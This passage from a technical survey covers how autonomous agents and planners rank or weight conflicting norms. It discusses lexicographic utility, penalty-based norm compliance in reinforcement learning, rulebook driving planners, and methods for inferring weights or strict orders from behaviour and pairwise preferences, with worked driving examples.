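- **Continuity:** if $q$ lies between $p$ and $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

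An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single number. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that without Continuity, the single number becomes a list of numbers that the agent compares lexicographically, using each number only to break ties in the ones before it.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequences of events by adding an axiom called Memorylessness. It holds that a past event either leaves the agent's preferences about the future unchanged or ends the matter, so that nothing afterwards makes a difference. The value of an event $e$ followed by a sequence $\tau$ is then

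$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\, u(\tau)$$

where $u$ and the reward $r$ are lists of numbers, and $\Gamma(e)$ is a matrix that takes the place of the usual discount factor. Its form lets higher-priority values affect lower-priority ones, but not the reverse.

A single reward cannot represent an agent's preferences if some outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are safe gambles, $p$ is better than $q$, and $p$ is mixed with the terrible outcome. The mixture is worse than $q$ at every nonzero probability of the terrible outcome and better than $q$ at zero. No mixture is exactly as good as $q$, so Continuity fails. If Continuity still holds among the safe gambles, the agent needs a reward with exactly two parts. The first measures the probability of staying safe, and the second ranks equally safe options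 as an ordinary single reward would.

The three forms of priority differ in which axioms they satisfy. Minimizing a weighted sum of expected violations satisfies all four. Comparing expected violations lexicographically does not satisfy Continuity, and a rulebook that leaves some rules unranked against each other does not satisfy Completeness.

Shakerinava and colleagues also show that giving up Continuity does little harm to planning. In a finite Markov decision process with discounting, an agent with strict priorities still has a policy that picks one action in each state and is best from every starting state. If a designer instead sets limits on expected violations, the best policy may have to choose actions at random.

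People may not want strict priorities. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so under a strict order the car ignores its user and stays in the garage. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives nobody would trade off may be less common in practice.

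### Penalties that enforce a stated order

A designer who has an order in mind may still need weights, because standard reinforcement learning maximizes a single reward. One way to supply them is a restraining bolt. The original version gave a learning agent an extra reward for satisfying each temporal-logic formula. This causes trouble with conditional norms, such as the rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. The rule is also satisfied when there are no pedestrians, so a car could collect rewards just by prolonging its trip (AIhub, *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper*, 2025). In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) replaced the rewards with penalties for violations, but they had to find the right penalties by trial and error.

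*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) calculates the penalties from a strict order of norms. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), with each norm as one objective. The method first finds every policy that would be best under some set of positive weights. From these it picks the policy that best respects the stated order, then solves for the smallest total penalty that makes this policy score better than all the others. This does not conflict with the impossibility proof, because a finite world has only finitely many policies that pick one action per state.

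They tested the method on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell. The merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through one such area. The method set the penalty at 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering danger. With these penalties, the merchant followed the order of the norms: it crossed the first dangerous area to reach the market and avoided a second that led to more resources.

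The more important norm therefore has the *smaller* penalty, probably because the merchant also earns money at the market and needs little extra incentive to go there, while the penalty for danger has to outweigh the resources beyond the second area. An observer who inferred these weights correctly and ranked the norms by them would get the order backwards.

Finding the two penalties took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. For larger problems, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler search for penalties by training agents with different values and scoring the results. Their scoring weights are powers of a number $b$. A large enough $b$ reproduces a strict order, but they deliberately chose a modest value of 10.

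They tested this on a version of Pac-Man in which the higher norm was to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points and the lower norm was not to eat the orange ghost. Raising $b$ reduced violations of the higher norm only slightly but increased violations of the lower norm considerably. For a designer who cares about both norms, this is a good argument against a strict order.

### Planning with rulebooks

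A planner with a strict order usually minimizes violations of the top rule, then minimizes violations of the second without making the first worse, and so on down the list. Penlington and colleagues point out that each stage ignores the rules below it. The planner can end up with a plan that no small change would improve, even though a quite different plan would be better.

Their alternative, Lexicographic Descent, minimizes a weighted sum of all the rules while gradually shrinking the weights of the lower ones. The lower rules can steer the search toward a better plan early on, before the higher rules dominate. In a two-rule test problem with 10,000 random starting points, the search reached the best solution from 2.5% of them when the weights shrank quickly and from all of them with the slowest schedule. The general guarantee covers only the top rule, and even for that rule the search may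 stop at a point that is not the best one.

Penlington and colleagues compared Lexicographic Descent with the stage-by-stage method on 150 driving scenarios from Waymo's public dataset, using five rules. The two methods tied in 117 scenarios, and Lexicographic Descent had lower average violations of every rule. They then built 15 variants of a scene in which another car cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. The stage-by-stage planner stayed behind that car every time. Lexicographic Descent changed lanes in 14 variants, and its driving was better under the strict order in 13.

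That count compares the planners one variant at a time. Averaged over all 15 variants, Lexicographic Descent violated the top rule, collision avoidance with a safety margin, by 0.0038, while the other planner violated it by 0.00006. A strict comparison of the averages would therefore favor the other planner, which stayed in the jam.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) gives up strict priority to gain speed. Its controller sorts nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency) and solves one optimization problem ten times a second. The penalty weights run from $10^8$ for the top tier to 1 for the bottom. Because the controller squares each violation, a top-tier violation of 0.0001 incurs the same penalty as a bottom-tier violation of 1. The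 paper therefore describes the result as a bias toward the higher tiers, not a guarantee.

With a 90-millisecond limit on the solver, the median solution took 28 milliseconds. The slowest took 104 milliseconds, exceeding the limit because the solver checks it only between iterations. Without the limit, the slowest took 5.74 seconds. About 12% of the limited runs stopped early and used the best plan found so far.

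In 150 Waymo scenarios, the controller's average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was only 0.04 percentage points below that of a replay of the recorded human driving. But the gap was 2.9 points for staying off surfaces that cars cannot cross, 2.3 for speed limits and 2.1 for staying within the drivable area. These larger gaps came mostly from scenarios where the controller's path diverged furthest from the human's.

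## Inferring weights from behavior

Weights can vary continuously, so an algorithm can infer them by repeated adjustment. It starts with a set of weights, predicts what an agent with those weights would do, compares the prediction with what the demonstrator did, and corrects the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz's inverse norm conflict resolution (INCR) works this way. Given the norms and a model of the environment, INCR searches for the weights that would bring their planner's behavior closest to the observed behavior.

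There is little published evidence of how well INCR works. Kasenberg describes the algorithm in a few sentences in a summary of his research. He reports that the planner and norm inference gave sensible results in simulated domains, but gives no test domains or results for INCR.

### From a record of behavior to a policy

The planner chooses actions in the product of the world and the norm automata, so INCR must also describe the demonstrator's behavior in that product. But the record does not include which norms the demonstrator was suspending.

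Kasenberg's summary does not describe how INCR fills this gap, but an observer can treat someone else's history the way Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner treats its own, and look for the suspensions that explain it with the lowest penalty. The observer can do this for a finished trip before knowing any weights, because a norm's weight multiplies the penalty for every way of suspending that norm by the same number.

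Each trip is now a sequence of product states and actions, and the observed policy is the fraction of times drivers took each action in each state. Suppose ten drivers in turn come up behind the van, with no room to pass the cyclist. If seven cross the line and three wait, the observed policy for that state gives crossing a probability of 0.7 and waiting 0.3. States that no driver reached contribute nothing.

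### Relative entropy and the softened choice rule

INCR looks for the weights whose optimal policy has the lowest relative entropy, or KL divergence, from the observed policy. If $p(a)$ is the observed probability of action $a$ in some state and $q(a)$ is the predicted one, the relative entropy in that state is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Relative entropy is zero if the predicted action frequencies match the observed ones and positive otherwise. For the ten drivers, a prediction that 60% cross and 40% wait scores about 0.02, while a prediction that 20% cross and 80% wait scores about 0.58. A prediction that everyone crosses scores infinity, because it gives zero probability to waiting, which three drivers did. If each state counts in proportion to how often the drivers were in it, minimizing relative entropy is the same as choosing the weights that make the observed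 actions most probable.

The planner's own policy usually makes all-or-nothing predictions, because it always takes the action with the lowest penalty. When the cyclist has a one-in-ten chance each second of riding on, crossing carries a penalty of $3.94\,w_B$ and waiting carries a penalty of $9.17\,w_C$, where C is the norm against holding up traffic. With $w_B$ fixed at 1, the planner waits if $w_C$ is below 0.43 and crosses if it is above. No value of $w_C$ predicts a seven-to-three split. Changing $w_C$ from 0.6 to 0.61 does not change the prediction, so an algorithm that adjusts weights in small steps has no information about which direction to adjust them. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, met the same difficulty when inferring rewards, and called the mapping from parameters to policies "both nonsmooth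 and highly redundant".

The usual remedy is a softened choice rule, under which the agent favors cheap actions but sometimes takes more expensive ones. Gradient descent, which INCR uses, needs some rule of this kind. A common version is

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{-\beta Q_w(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta Q_w(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q_w(s,a)$ is the expected violation cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Value iteration computes it, with the minimum over actions replaced by the smooth approximation $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{-\beta Q_w(s,a)}$. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the action with the lowest $Q_w$, and as $\beta$ grows, the agent's choice rule approaches the planner's.

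If $\beta = 1$ and the van street is treated as a single choice between crossing and waiting, the predicted share of drivers who cross is 23% when $w_C$ is 0.3, 50% at 0.43 and 83% at 0.6. Every small change in the weight now changes the score. The predicted share matches the observed 70% when $w_C$ is about 0.52, where the relative entropy is zero.

The softened rule also assumes that all ten drivers have the same weights and that the three who waited departed from them by chance, although those three may have cared more about the line.

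### Adjusting the weights

Kasenberg says that INCR minimizes relative entropy by "fixed-point iteration and gradient descent". The softened rule above shows how the two can fit together. Let $N_i(s,a)$ be the discounted number of steps for which the agent can expect to suspend norm $i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$N_i(s,a) = x_i(a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi_w(a' \mid s')\, N_i(s',a')$$

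where $x_i(a)$ is 1 if the action suspends norm $i$ and 0 if it keeps it. The unknown $N_i$ appears on both sides. Fixed-point iteration solves such an equation by starting with a guess, calculating the right side, and using the result as the next guess. $N_i$ is also the rate at which $Q_w$ rises with $w_i$, so the slope of the relative entropy in state $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial w_i} = \beta \Big[ \sum_a p(a)\, N_i(s,a) - \sum_a \pi_w(a \mid s)\, N_i(s,a) \Big]$$

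The first sum is how much the demonstrators suspend norm $i$, and the second is how much the current weights predict they will. Gradient descent lowers a norm's weight if the demonstrators suspend it more than predicted, and raises it if they suspend it less. Suppose the current weights are $w_B = 1$ and $w_C = 0.6$, which predict that 83% of drivers cross. Only 70% did, so the next step raises $w_B$ and lowers $w_C$.

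Each change in the weights requires solving the planning problem again, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of norms. Scheutz and Little write in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that INCR and related methods from their group had formal guarantees but "were only feasible in small domains". One of the related methods searches for a small set of norms and their weights together, which Kasenberg had listed as future work.

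The newer method speeds up learning by dropping the weights. It observes norm-following agents in a deterministic environment. If all of them take the same action in a state, it treats that action as obligatory there. If they take different actions, it treats all of those as permitted and any action no agent took as forbidden. From the ten drivers, it would learn that crossing and waiting are both permitted, but not how the drivers weighed the line against the traffic.

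### One choice worked by hand

INCR returns a single set of weights, even if a wide range of them would fit the data. For example, very different weights could explain why the vacuum robot phoned the human to warn them about the broken glass and left it on the floor instead of vacuuming it up.

Suppose an observer knows the probabilities and the discount factor but not the weights. Let $w_1$ be the weight of keeping rooms clean, $w_2$ of avoiding damage, $w_3$ of preventing injury and $w_4$ of not interrupting. Vacuuming costs $w_2$, and giving the warning costs $0.99 \times 0.8\,w_4 + w_1/(1 - 0.99)$. Leaving ties aside, the robot's choice shows that

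$$0.792\,w_4 + 100\,w_1 < w_2$$

Only the ratios between weights affect this comparison, so the observer can set $w_1$ to 1 and plot the others. In the plot, # marks the weights that fit the choice, and o marks the weights Kasenberg and Scheutz gave the robot.

```
 w2
500 |##################################################
450 |############################################
400 |######################################
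350 |################################
300 |#########################
250 |###################
200 |o############
150 |######
100 |
 50 |
  0 +---------+---------+---------+---------+---------+
    0        100       200       300       400       500  w4
```

The region has no upper limit. Avoiding damage must weigh more than 100 times as much as cleaning, but the choice does not show that damage matters more to the robot than interrupting does. Weights of 1,000 for damage and 1,100 for interrupting also fit, because $0.792 \times 1{,}100 + 100 = 971.2$, which is less than 1,000. The interruption was uncertain and one step away, so the robot could risk it even if it gave interruptions the higher weight.

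Other options the robot passed up give more inequalities, though some are redundant. For example, the robot could have warned the human and vacuumed later. It never did, so $100\,w_1 < w_2$, which already follows from the first inequality.

The earlier scenario, in which the robot could not give a warning and vacuumed the glass, sets an upper limit on $w_2$. If the robot had left the glass forever, the human would have walked into it about 6.5 times, counting later collisions for less. Vacuuming was better, so $w_2 < 100\,w_1 + 6.5\,w_3$. Even if the observer knew the other three weights, these two scenarios would only narrow $w_2$, which was actually 200, to between 104 and about 260,000.

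Gradient descent would still return a number, but it would be arbitrary. If the robot gives the warning every time, raising $w_2$ always makes the warning more probable under the softened rule, so with only the phone call as data, the weight would keep rising until the algorithm stopped.

### How this differs from learning a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning often describes the reward as a weighted sum of features that a designer chooses, such as the number of seconds a car spends over the line. INCR has the same structure, with suspended norms as the features. The two approaches are equivalent for a norm like B, which forbids something at every moment, because the driver suspends B for exactly as many seconds as she is over the line.

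A learned reward and an automaton for a norm differ if obeying the norm depends on what happened earlier, as in the consent test that Kasenberg and colleagues ran on a care robot. Each signal came in only one step in ten, and between signals the robot that had learned a reward could not tell what the person wanted. Its error rate of 30% to 70% is roughly what guessing would produce. An automaton for the consent norm keeps track of the last signal.

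Someone still has to supply the statement "consent given". Kasenberg and colleagues accept this, but point out that inverse reinforcement learning also needs someone to supply its features. The one-sided comparison is a more serious weakness. They generated the demonstrations with their own norm planner and do not report running norm inference on them. They say norm inference could find the consent norm in principle, but that the search would take a long time because the formula is complex.

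They ran norm inference on a demonstrator that had no norms. In each of 50 trials, an agent moved around a 16-cell grid with random rewards, and one in five of its moves did not go as intended. In many trials, an agent that followed an inferred formula earned about as much reward as the demonstrator.

Scheutz and Little go further and argue that inverse reinforcement learning can represent only choices of action, not norm conflicts. That seems too strong, because a reward can represent the driver's conflict with one feature for the seconds spent over the line and another for the seconds spent too close to the cyclist. The argument does apply to a reward that assigns a number to each state without indicating which norm the number comes from.

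### Weights inside an STL formula

INCR needs a model of the environment and has to plan repeatedly. Pairwise judgments remove both requirements, because once someone has said which of two recorded drives is better, the analyst only has to score those two drives.

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, do this with weighted STL, which puts the weights inside the formula. It multiplies each margin by a positive weight before taking the smallest (for "and" and "always") or the largest (for "eventually"):

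$$r(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2) = \min(w_1\, r(\varphi_1),\; w_2\, r(\varphi_2))$$

$$r(G\,\varphi) = \min_t\, w_t\, r(\varphi, t) \qquad\quad r(F\,\varphi) = \max_t\, w_t\, r(\varphi, t)$$

A weight can therefore belong to a rule or to a moment in time. If the analyst leaves the weights as unknowns, the formula is parametric. The learning problem is then to find positive weights such that, in every pair, the preferred drive $s^+$ scores higher than the other drive $s^-$:

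$$r(s^+, \varphi_w) > r(s^-, \varphi_w)$$

If no weights satisfy every pair, the method looks for weights that satisfy as many as possible. Karagulle and colleagues prove that searching weights of at most 1 is enough, because scaling all the weights by the same factor leaves every comparison the same.

They describe the method as safe because a positive weight can change the size of a score but not its sign. A drive scores above zero if it satisfies the formula by some margin and below zero if it violates the formula by some margin, so no weights can rank a drive of the second kind above one of the first. If a user prefers a rolling stop to a full one, the method cannot fit that preference.

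This guarantee does not help when norms conflict. On the van street, each of the driver's three options breaks one rule, so all three score below zero and their ranking depends only on the weights. Since no option breaks more than one rule, the weights must satisfy the same inequalities as in a weighted sum. If an option broke several rules, weighted STL would count only the largest weighted violation.

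The weights are also easy to misread. Suppose the street is wide enough for the driver to obey both A and B. On one pass she leaves 0.2 meters more than the safe distance from the cyclist and stays 0.6 meters from the line. On another, these margins are 0.5 and 0.3 meters. Each pass's score is its smallest weighted margin. With equal weights, the passes score 0.2 and 0.3, so the second is better. With a weight of 4 on A and 1 on B, they score 0.6 and 0.3, so the first is better. A user who prefers the first pass wants more room at the line, yet the fitted formula has a higher weight on the cyclist rule. When the driver breaks A, however, its higher weight makes the violation count as worse. Weights fitted to judgments of lawful driving are therefore a poor basis for predicting which rule someone would break.

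### The stop sign and the crosswalk

The pilot study by Karagulle and colleagues used only lawful driving, in two simulated scenes. In one, a car had to come to a complete stop at a stop sign. In the other, it approached a crosswalk while a pedestrian was crossing and had to slow down or stop. They simulated 100 drives for each scene and made 50 pairs. Eight people aged 25 to 35 judged the pairs for each scene.

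Karagulle and colleagues had to change the stop-sign rule before the method could work. The rule requires the speed to be exactly zero, a condition that a car cannot satisfy with any margin, so every lawful drive would have scored zero regardless of the weights. They replaced this condition with a marker that is positive infinity when the car has stopped and negative infinity when it has not, so that the rest of the formula determines the score.

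They fitted weights to 35 of each person's judgments and tested them on the other 15, repeating this for ten random splits. One version tried 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the best. Another used gradient descent, with smooth versions of the minimum and maximum and a logistic curve in place of the yes-or-no count of satisfied pairs. For comparison, they trained two standard methods on the frequencies in each drive's motion and its unweighted robustness: the Bradley–Terry model, which applies a softened choice rule to pairs, and a support vector machine, a common type of classifier. The table gives the average accuracy on the test pairs.

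| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Weighted STL, gradient descent | 72.4% | too slow to run |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

With eight people per scene, these differences are too small to show that weighted STL predicts preferences better than the standard methods. Part of the error at the stop sign came from participants' inconsistent answers. They answered those questions twice, and all the methods predicted less well for people who were less consistent.

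The methods differed most clearly when one of the two drives broke the law. Using one participant's data, Karagulle and colleagues tested each method on 100 pairs of a lawful and an unlawful stop. Weighted STL chose the lawful stop every time, as it is guaranteed to. After training on lawful drives only, the Bradley–Terry model chose it 40% of the time and the support vector machine 31%. Adding 50 mixed pairs to the training data raised these figures to 87% and 100%. A standard method can therefore learn to prefer lawful driving if its training data include enough violations, but it can't guarantee that preference in new cases.

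Random search was faster than gradient descent here and at least as accurate. Karagulle and colleagues warn that making the minimum and maximum too soft could undermine the safety guarantee. They also found that judging even 50 pairs could overwhelm a participant, which limits how many weights researchers can fit for one person.

### Better solvers and the limits of a formula

Random search and gradient descent can both miss the weights that satisfy the most pairs. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve exactly given enough time. Weights multiply one another inside nested formulas, so they took logarithms to turn the products into sums. Because logarithms exist only for positive numbers, they first removed every part of the formula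 whose sign differs from that of the whole, which cannot affect the score under any weights. If what remained was all negative, they used absolute values.

In a small navigation task, they learned weights from five pairs of robot paths and used those weights to plan a new path. Reversing a single judgment changed the planned path. They also learned to rank Formula 1 drivers from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 Monza races, and tested the result on the 2025 race. Excluding cars that did not start or finish, the new method ordered 92.9% of the training pairs correctly, compared with an average of 86.7% for random search. This advantage did not carry over to the 2025 race, where the new method scored 81.7% and random search averaged 82.5%.

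With the missing cars included, the method scored 85.3% on both the training races and the test race. Without the formula's clause about lap times, it scored 90.2% in training but only 64.7% on the test. An incomplete list of rules can fit old data well and still predict badly.

The 2025 method can also use demonstrations instead of judgments, searching for the weights that give them the highest total score. This version seems unlikely to reveal priorities, because if the demonstrations obey all the rules, raising a weight never lowers their total. Setting every weight to its upper limit then always gives the highest possible score, unless the analyst penalizes large weights. INCR avoids this problem by comparing what the demonstrator did with what else was possible.

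*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also starts from pairwise judgments, but uses automata learning to recover preferences over the formulas themselves.

Even a perfect solver can fail if no weights produce the ranking that a person gave. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) studies which rankings a weighted formula can express. In one example, there are two requirements, $x \ge 0$ and $y \ge 0$, and four signals ordered from large $x$ and small $y$ to small $x$ and large $y$. The formula can produce only 7 of the 24 possible rankings. Its score is the smaller of the weighted margins by which the two requirements are met, so the score peaks somewhere along the sequence and falls off on either side, and the formula cannot represent someone who likes both extremes and dislikes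 the middle.

Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or", and weighting each copy separately, makes all 24 rankings possible without changing the formula's meaning. Joining the copies with "and" adds just as many weights but no new rankings. An analyst who cannot fit someone's judgments should therefore check how the formula is written before concluding that the person is inconsistent. Realistic formulas can also be limited in this way. In a robot navigation task, Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues found that a practical formula may be unable to produce every ranking of a set of similar paths, even though it could do so for a larger set of other paths.

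## Learning a strict order of rules from choices

A program can fit weights by changing them a little at a time, but it can't learn a strict order this way, because the rule about the cyclist must rank either above or below the rule about the solid line. Most methods for learning a strict order therefore sort the rules, and for each choice they use only which of the two options broke each rule more.

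### Placing one rule at a time

The simplest method comes from research on human judgment. To explain how people guess which of two German cities is larger, psychologists proposed that people go through a list of cues, such as whether a city has a soccer team in the national league, and stop at the first cue on which the cities differ. *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* (Schmitt and Martignon, 2006) studies how to find the best order for the cues. Replacing the cities with courses of behavior and the cues with rules turns this into the problem of inferring a strict order of rules.

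Say that a rule counts against a choice if the driver's option breaks it and the option she rejected does not. The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the best-looking step each time and never goes back:

1. Find the rule that counts against the fewest choices, and give it the next place in the order.
2. Delete every choice in which only one of the two options breaks that rule. Lower rules cannot affect those choices.
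3. Repeat with the rules and choices that remain.

Suppose an observer has recorded five choices. Rule A protects cyclists, B forbids crossing the solid line, C forbids holding up traffic, and D is the speed limit. Each option either breaks or obeys each rule.

| | What the driver did | Broke | What she could have done | Would have broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crossed the line to pass a cyclist | B | Squeezed past | A |
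| 2 | Crossed the line to pass a parked van | B | Waited behind it | C |
| 3 | Waited behind a cyclist | C | Squeezed past | A |
| 4 | Crossed the line and sped past a tractor | B, D | Stayed behind it | C |
| 5 | Sped up to finish overtaking before the solid line began | D | Finished over the line | B |

None of these choices counts against rule A, while three count against B, one against C and two against D. The observer therefore ranks A first and deletes choices 1 and 3. Only choice 3 counted against C, so the observer ranks C second and deletes choices 2 and 4. Choice 5 counts against D, so B ranks third and D last.

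Choices 2, 3 and 5 would have been enough to fix this order, because each compares two neighbors in it. Without choice 5, the algorithm would have placed B and D arbitrarily, and its output would have looked just as complete. (Schmitt and Martignon also work out how the number of examples a learner needs grows with the number of rules.)

If any order explains every choice, the greedy algorithm finds one. The top rule of such an order cannot count against any choice, so the algorithm always has a rule to start with. It may pick a different rule that counts against no choice, but the order still explains every choice after that rule is moved to the top. The moved rule decides some choices correctly, and the other rules decide the rest in the same order as before.

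The psychologists' procedure, "take-the-best", lacks this guarantee. It ranks each cue once, by how often the cue is right when the two options differ on it, without deleting any comparisons. Schmitt and Martignon give an example with three cues and four comparisons in which one order explains all four, but take-the-best gets one wrong.

### When no order fits

Now suppose the driver is late one day and squeezes past a cyclist instead of waiting. This contradicts choice 3, and every rule now counts against at least one choice. A and C tie for the fewest, with one each. Whichever the algorithm puts on top, the resulting order gets one of the six choices wrong, and no order could do better.

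The greedy algorithm can also produce an order much worse than the best one. One of Schmitt and Martignon's examples, translated to driving, has six rules, one of which never makes a difference. A driver crosses the solid line twice for no reason. On four other trips, she breaks a different minor rule each time to avoid crossing it. Ranking the line rule first explains those four trips and gets only the two pointless crossings wrong. But the line rule counts against two choices and each minor rule against only one, so the algorithm ranks the line rule last and gets all six choices wrong.

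With $n$ rules, the greedy order makes at most $n$ times as many errors as the best order, and in examples like this one it makes $n/2$ times as many. Schmitt and Martignon prove that finding the order with the fewest errors is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find it, or even guarantee to stay within a fixed multiple of the fewest errors. This remains true when some ranking of the options fits all the driver's choices but no strict order of the rules does.

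A program can still find the best order for a short list of rules. The errors that a rule adds depend on which rules rank above it, but not on how those rules are ordered among themselves, so the program can work through sets of rules instead of complete orders. The 19 driving rules of Chang and colleagues have about $10^{17}$ strict orders but only 524,288 sets, which an ordinary computer can handle. The 200 or so rules that Censi and colleagues expect a whole jurisdiction to need have too many sets to work through, and an analyst would have to settle for a good order that may not be the best.

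### How linguists rank constraints

Linguists had been working on a version of this problem since the 1990s. Optimality Theory holds that all languages share the same constraints on the forms of words, and that grammars differ only in how they rank those constraints when they conflict. For example, the English word "bus" became *basu* in Japanese. The extra vowel breaks a constraint against adding sounds. Leaving the word unchanged would have broken a constraint against ending a syllable with a consonant, and dropping the *s* would have broken one against deleting sounds. The constraint against adding sounds must therefore rank below the other two, but this example doesn't show how those two rank relative to each other. The van street example had the same structure, with the solid line rule ranked lowest.

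Tesar and Smolensky (1998), in *Learnability in optimality theory*, showed how a learner can deduce the ranking by "constraint demotion". As the linguist Tamás Bíró explains in lecture slides, every constraint that favors a rejected form over the observed one must rank below at least one constraint that favors the observed form. The learner starts with all constraints in a single tier. Whenever an example fails this condition, the learner moves the offending constraints to just below the highest-ranked constraint that favors the observed form.

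On the first five driving choices, constraint demotion gives these tiers:

| After choice | Tiers, from most to least important |
|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C and D together |
| 1 | A, C and D; then B |
| 2 | No change |
| 3 | A and D; then B and C |
| 4 | A; then C; then B and D |
| 5 | A; then C; then B; then D |

The result matches the greedy order, but the intermediate tiers can be misread. After choice 1, C and D rank above B only because that choice didn't require moving them. A rulebook would leave C and D unranked relative to B.

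Demotion becomes more useful when the rejected options are missing from the data, as when a child hears what people say but not the forms they avoid. In the "error-driven" version, the learner predicts a form with its current ranking, and if people say something else, it treats its prediction as the rejected form. An observer with only a recording of a drive could similarly plan a route with the current order, compare it with the driver's, and demote whatever rules make the planned route look better. In a later book, Tesar and Smolensky (2000) also address the ambiguity of what a learner hears, since sound alone does not determine a word's structure. An observer who cannot see which norms a driver is suspending has a similar difficulty.

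Bíró notes that the method gets stuck if the data contain errors. For example, of the two contradictory choices about squeezing past a cyclist, one demotes C below A and the other demotes A below C, so a learner who keeps going through the data never stops. The greedy algorithm, by contrast, always finishes. Ties can also cause problems. The linguist Paul Boersma traced one problem in the error-driven version to the way it pools the violations of all the constraints in a tier, and proposed treating tied constraints as if their order could vary.

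### Near-ties and contradictory choices

Violation scores in meters or seconds rarely tie exactly, so under a strict order, one more centimeter of room for the cyclist would outweigh any amount of line-crossing, and the lower rules would almost never matter. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) avoids this with a method called LORI, which can treat nearly equal scores as ties and allows for choices that contradict each other.

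LORI represents a person's priorities as a list of reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$, with the most important first. The probability that option $x$ is clearly better than option $y$ on reward $i$ is

$$P(x \succ_i y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i\,(r_i(x) - r_i(y) - \varepsilon_i)}}$$

The threshold $\varepsilon_i$ is how large a difference must be before it is more likely than not to count, and $\alpha_i$ measures how consistent the person is. Whatever probability remains, after the chances that $x$ is clearly better and that $y$ is, goes to a near-tie, written $x \equiv_i y$. A reward matters only if all the higher ones are near-ties, so the probability of choosing $x$ is

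$$P(x \succ y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} P(x \succ_i y) \prod_{j<i} P(x \equiv_j y)$$

Suppose a driver puts clearance from the cyclist first and staying behind the line second, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ meters and $\alpha = 10$ for both. If one way of passing leaves the cyclist 0.1 meters more room than another but goes 0.8 meters further over the line, she chooses it only 27% of the time, because the difference in clearance usually seems negligible to her. If it leaves 0.5 meters more room instead, she chooses it 95% of the time.

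Hüyük and colleagues point out that near-ties can make preferences circular. Suppose the same driver compares three passes:

- Pass 1 leaves 1.00 meters of clearance and stays behind the line.
- Pass 2 leaves 1.15 meters and goes 0.4 meters over.
- Pass 3 leaves 1.30 meters and goes 0.8 meters over.

She usually prefers pass 1 to pass 2 and pass 2 to pass 3, because neighboring passes differ too little in clearance for it to matter. But she usually prefers pass 3 to pass 1, because it leaves 0.3 meters more clearance. The greedy algorithm would have to count one of these judgments as an error, although all three follow from the same priorities.

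LORI uses gradient descent to find the reward functions and thresholds that make the observed choices most probable. It learns the reward functions as well as their order, whereas the greedy algorithm needs a list of rules. An analyst who already has a set of written norms could instead set each reward to the negative of a norm's violation score and fit only the thresholds, the consistency and the order.

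In one test, Hüyük and colleagues simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts wanted first to keep a patient's average white blood cell count above a threshold, and then to shrink the tumor. From 1,000 comparisons of treatment histories, LORI predicted new comparisons with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for a method that fits a single reward. Over five runs, LORI's accuracy varied by 2.7 points, nearly as much as its lead. LORI also had an advantage because its own model had generated the comparisons. When a single weighted reward generated them instead, the two methods did equally well, at 96.9% and 97.0%, so LORI's extra flexibility did little harm to its accuracy.

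Another simulation suggests that the lowest priorities in a long order are hard to learn. The simulated person had ten ranked rewards, and LORI had 10,000 comparisons to learn from. Its predictions improved as it used more rewards, up to seven, and then stopped improving because the higher-ranked rewards left so few comparisons for the lower ones to decide.

They then applied LORI to real decisions about which patients received donated livers in the United States. The data covered 4,070 patients on the waiting list in 2019 and 3,942 organs. Each time an organ went to one patient and not to another, that counted as a preference, for a total of 2,450,718. "Need" reflected how soon a patient would die without a transplant, and "benefit" how many days of life the organ would add. The single-reward method found

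$$r = 0.0086 \times \text{benefit} + 0.0137 \times \text{need}$$

so that one day of need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference in need. LORI found

$$r_1 = 0.0001 \times \text{benefit} + 0.0139 \times \text{need}, \qquad r_2 = 0.0562 \times \text{benefit} + 0.0002 \times \text{need}$$

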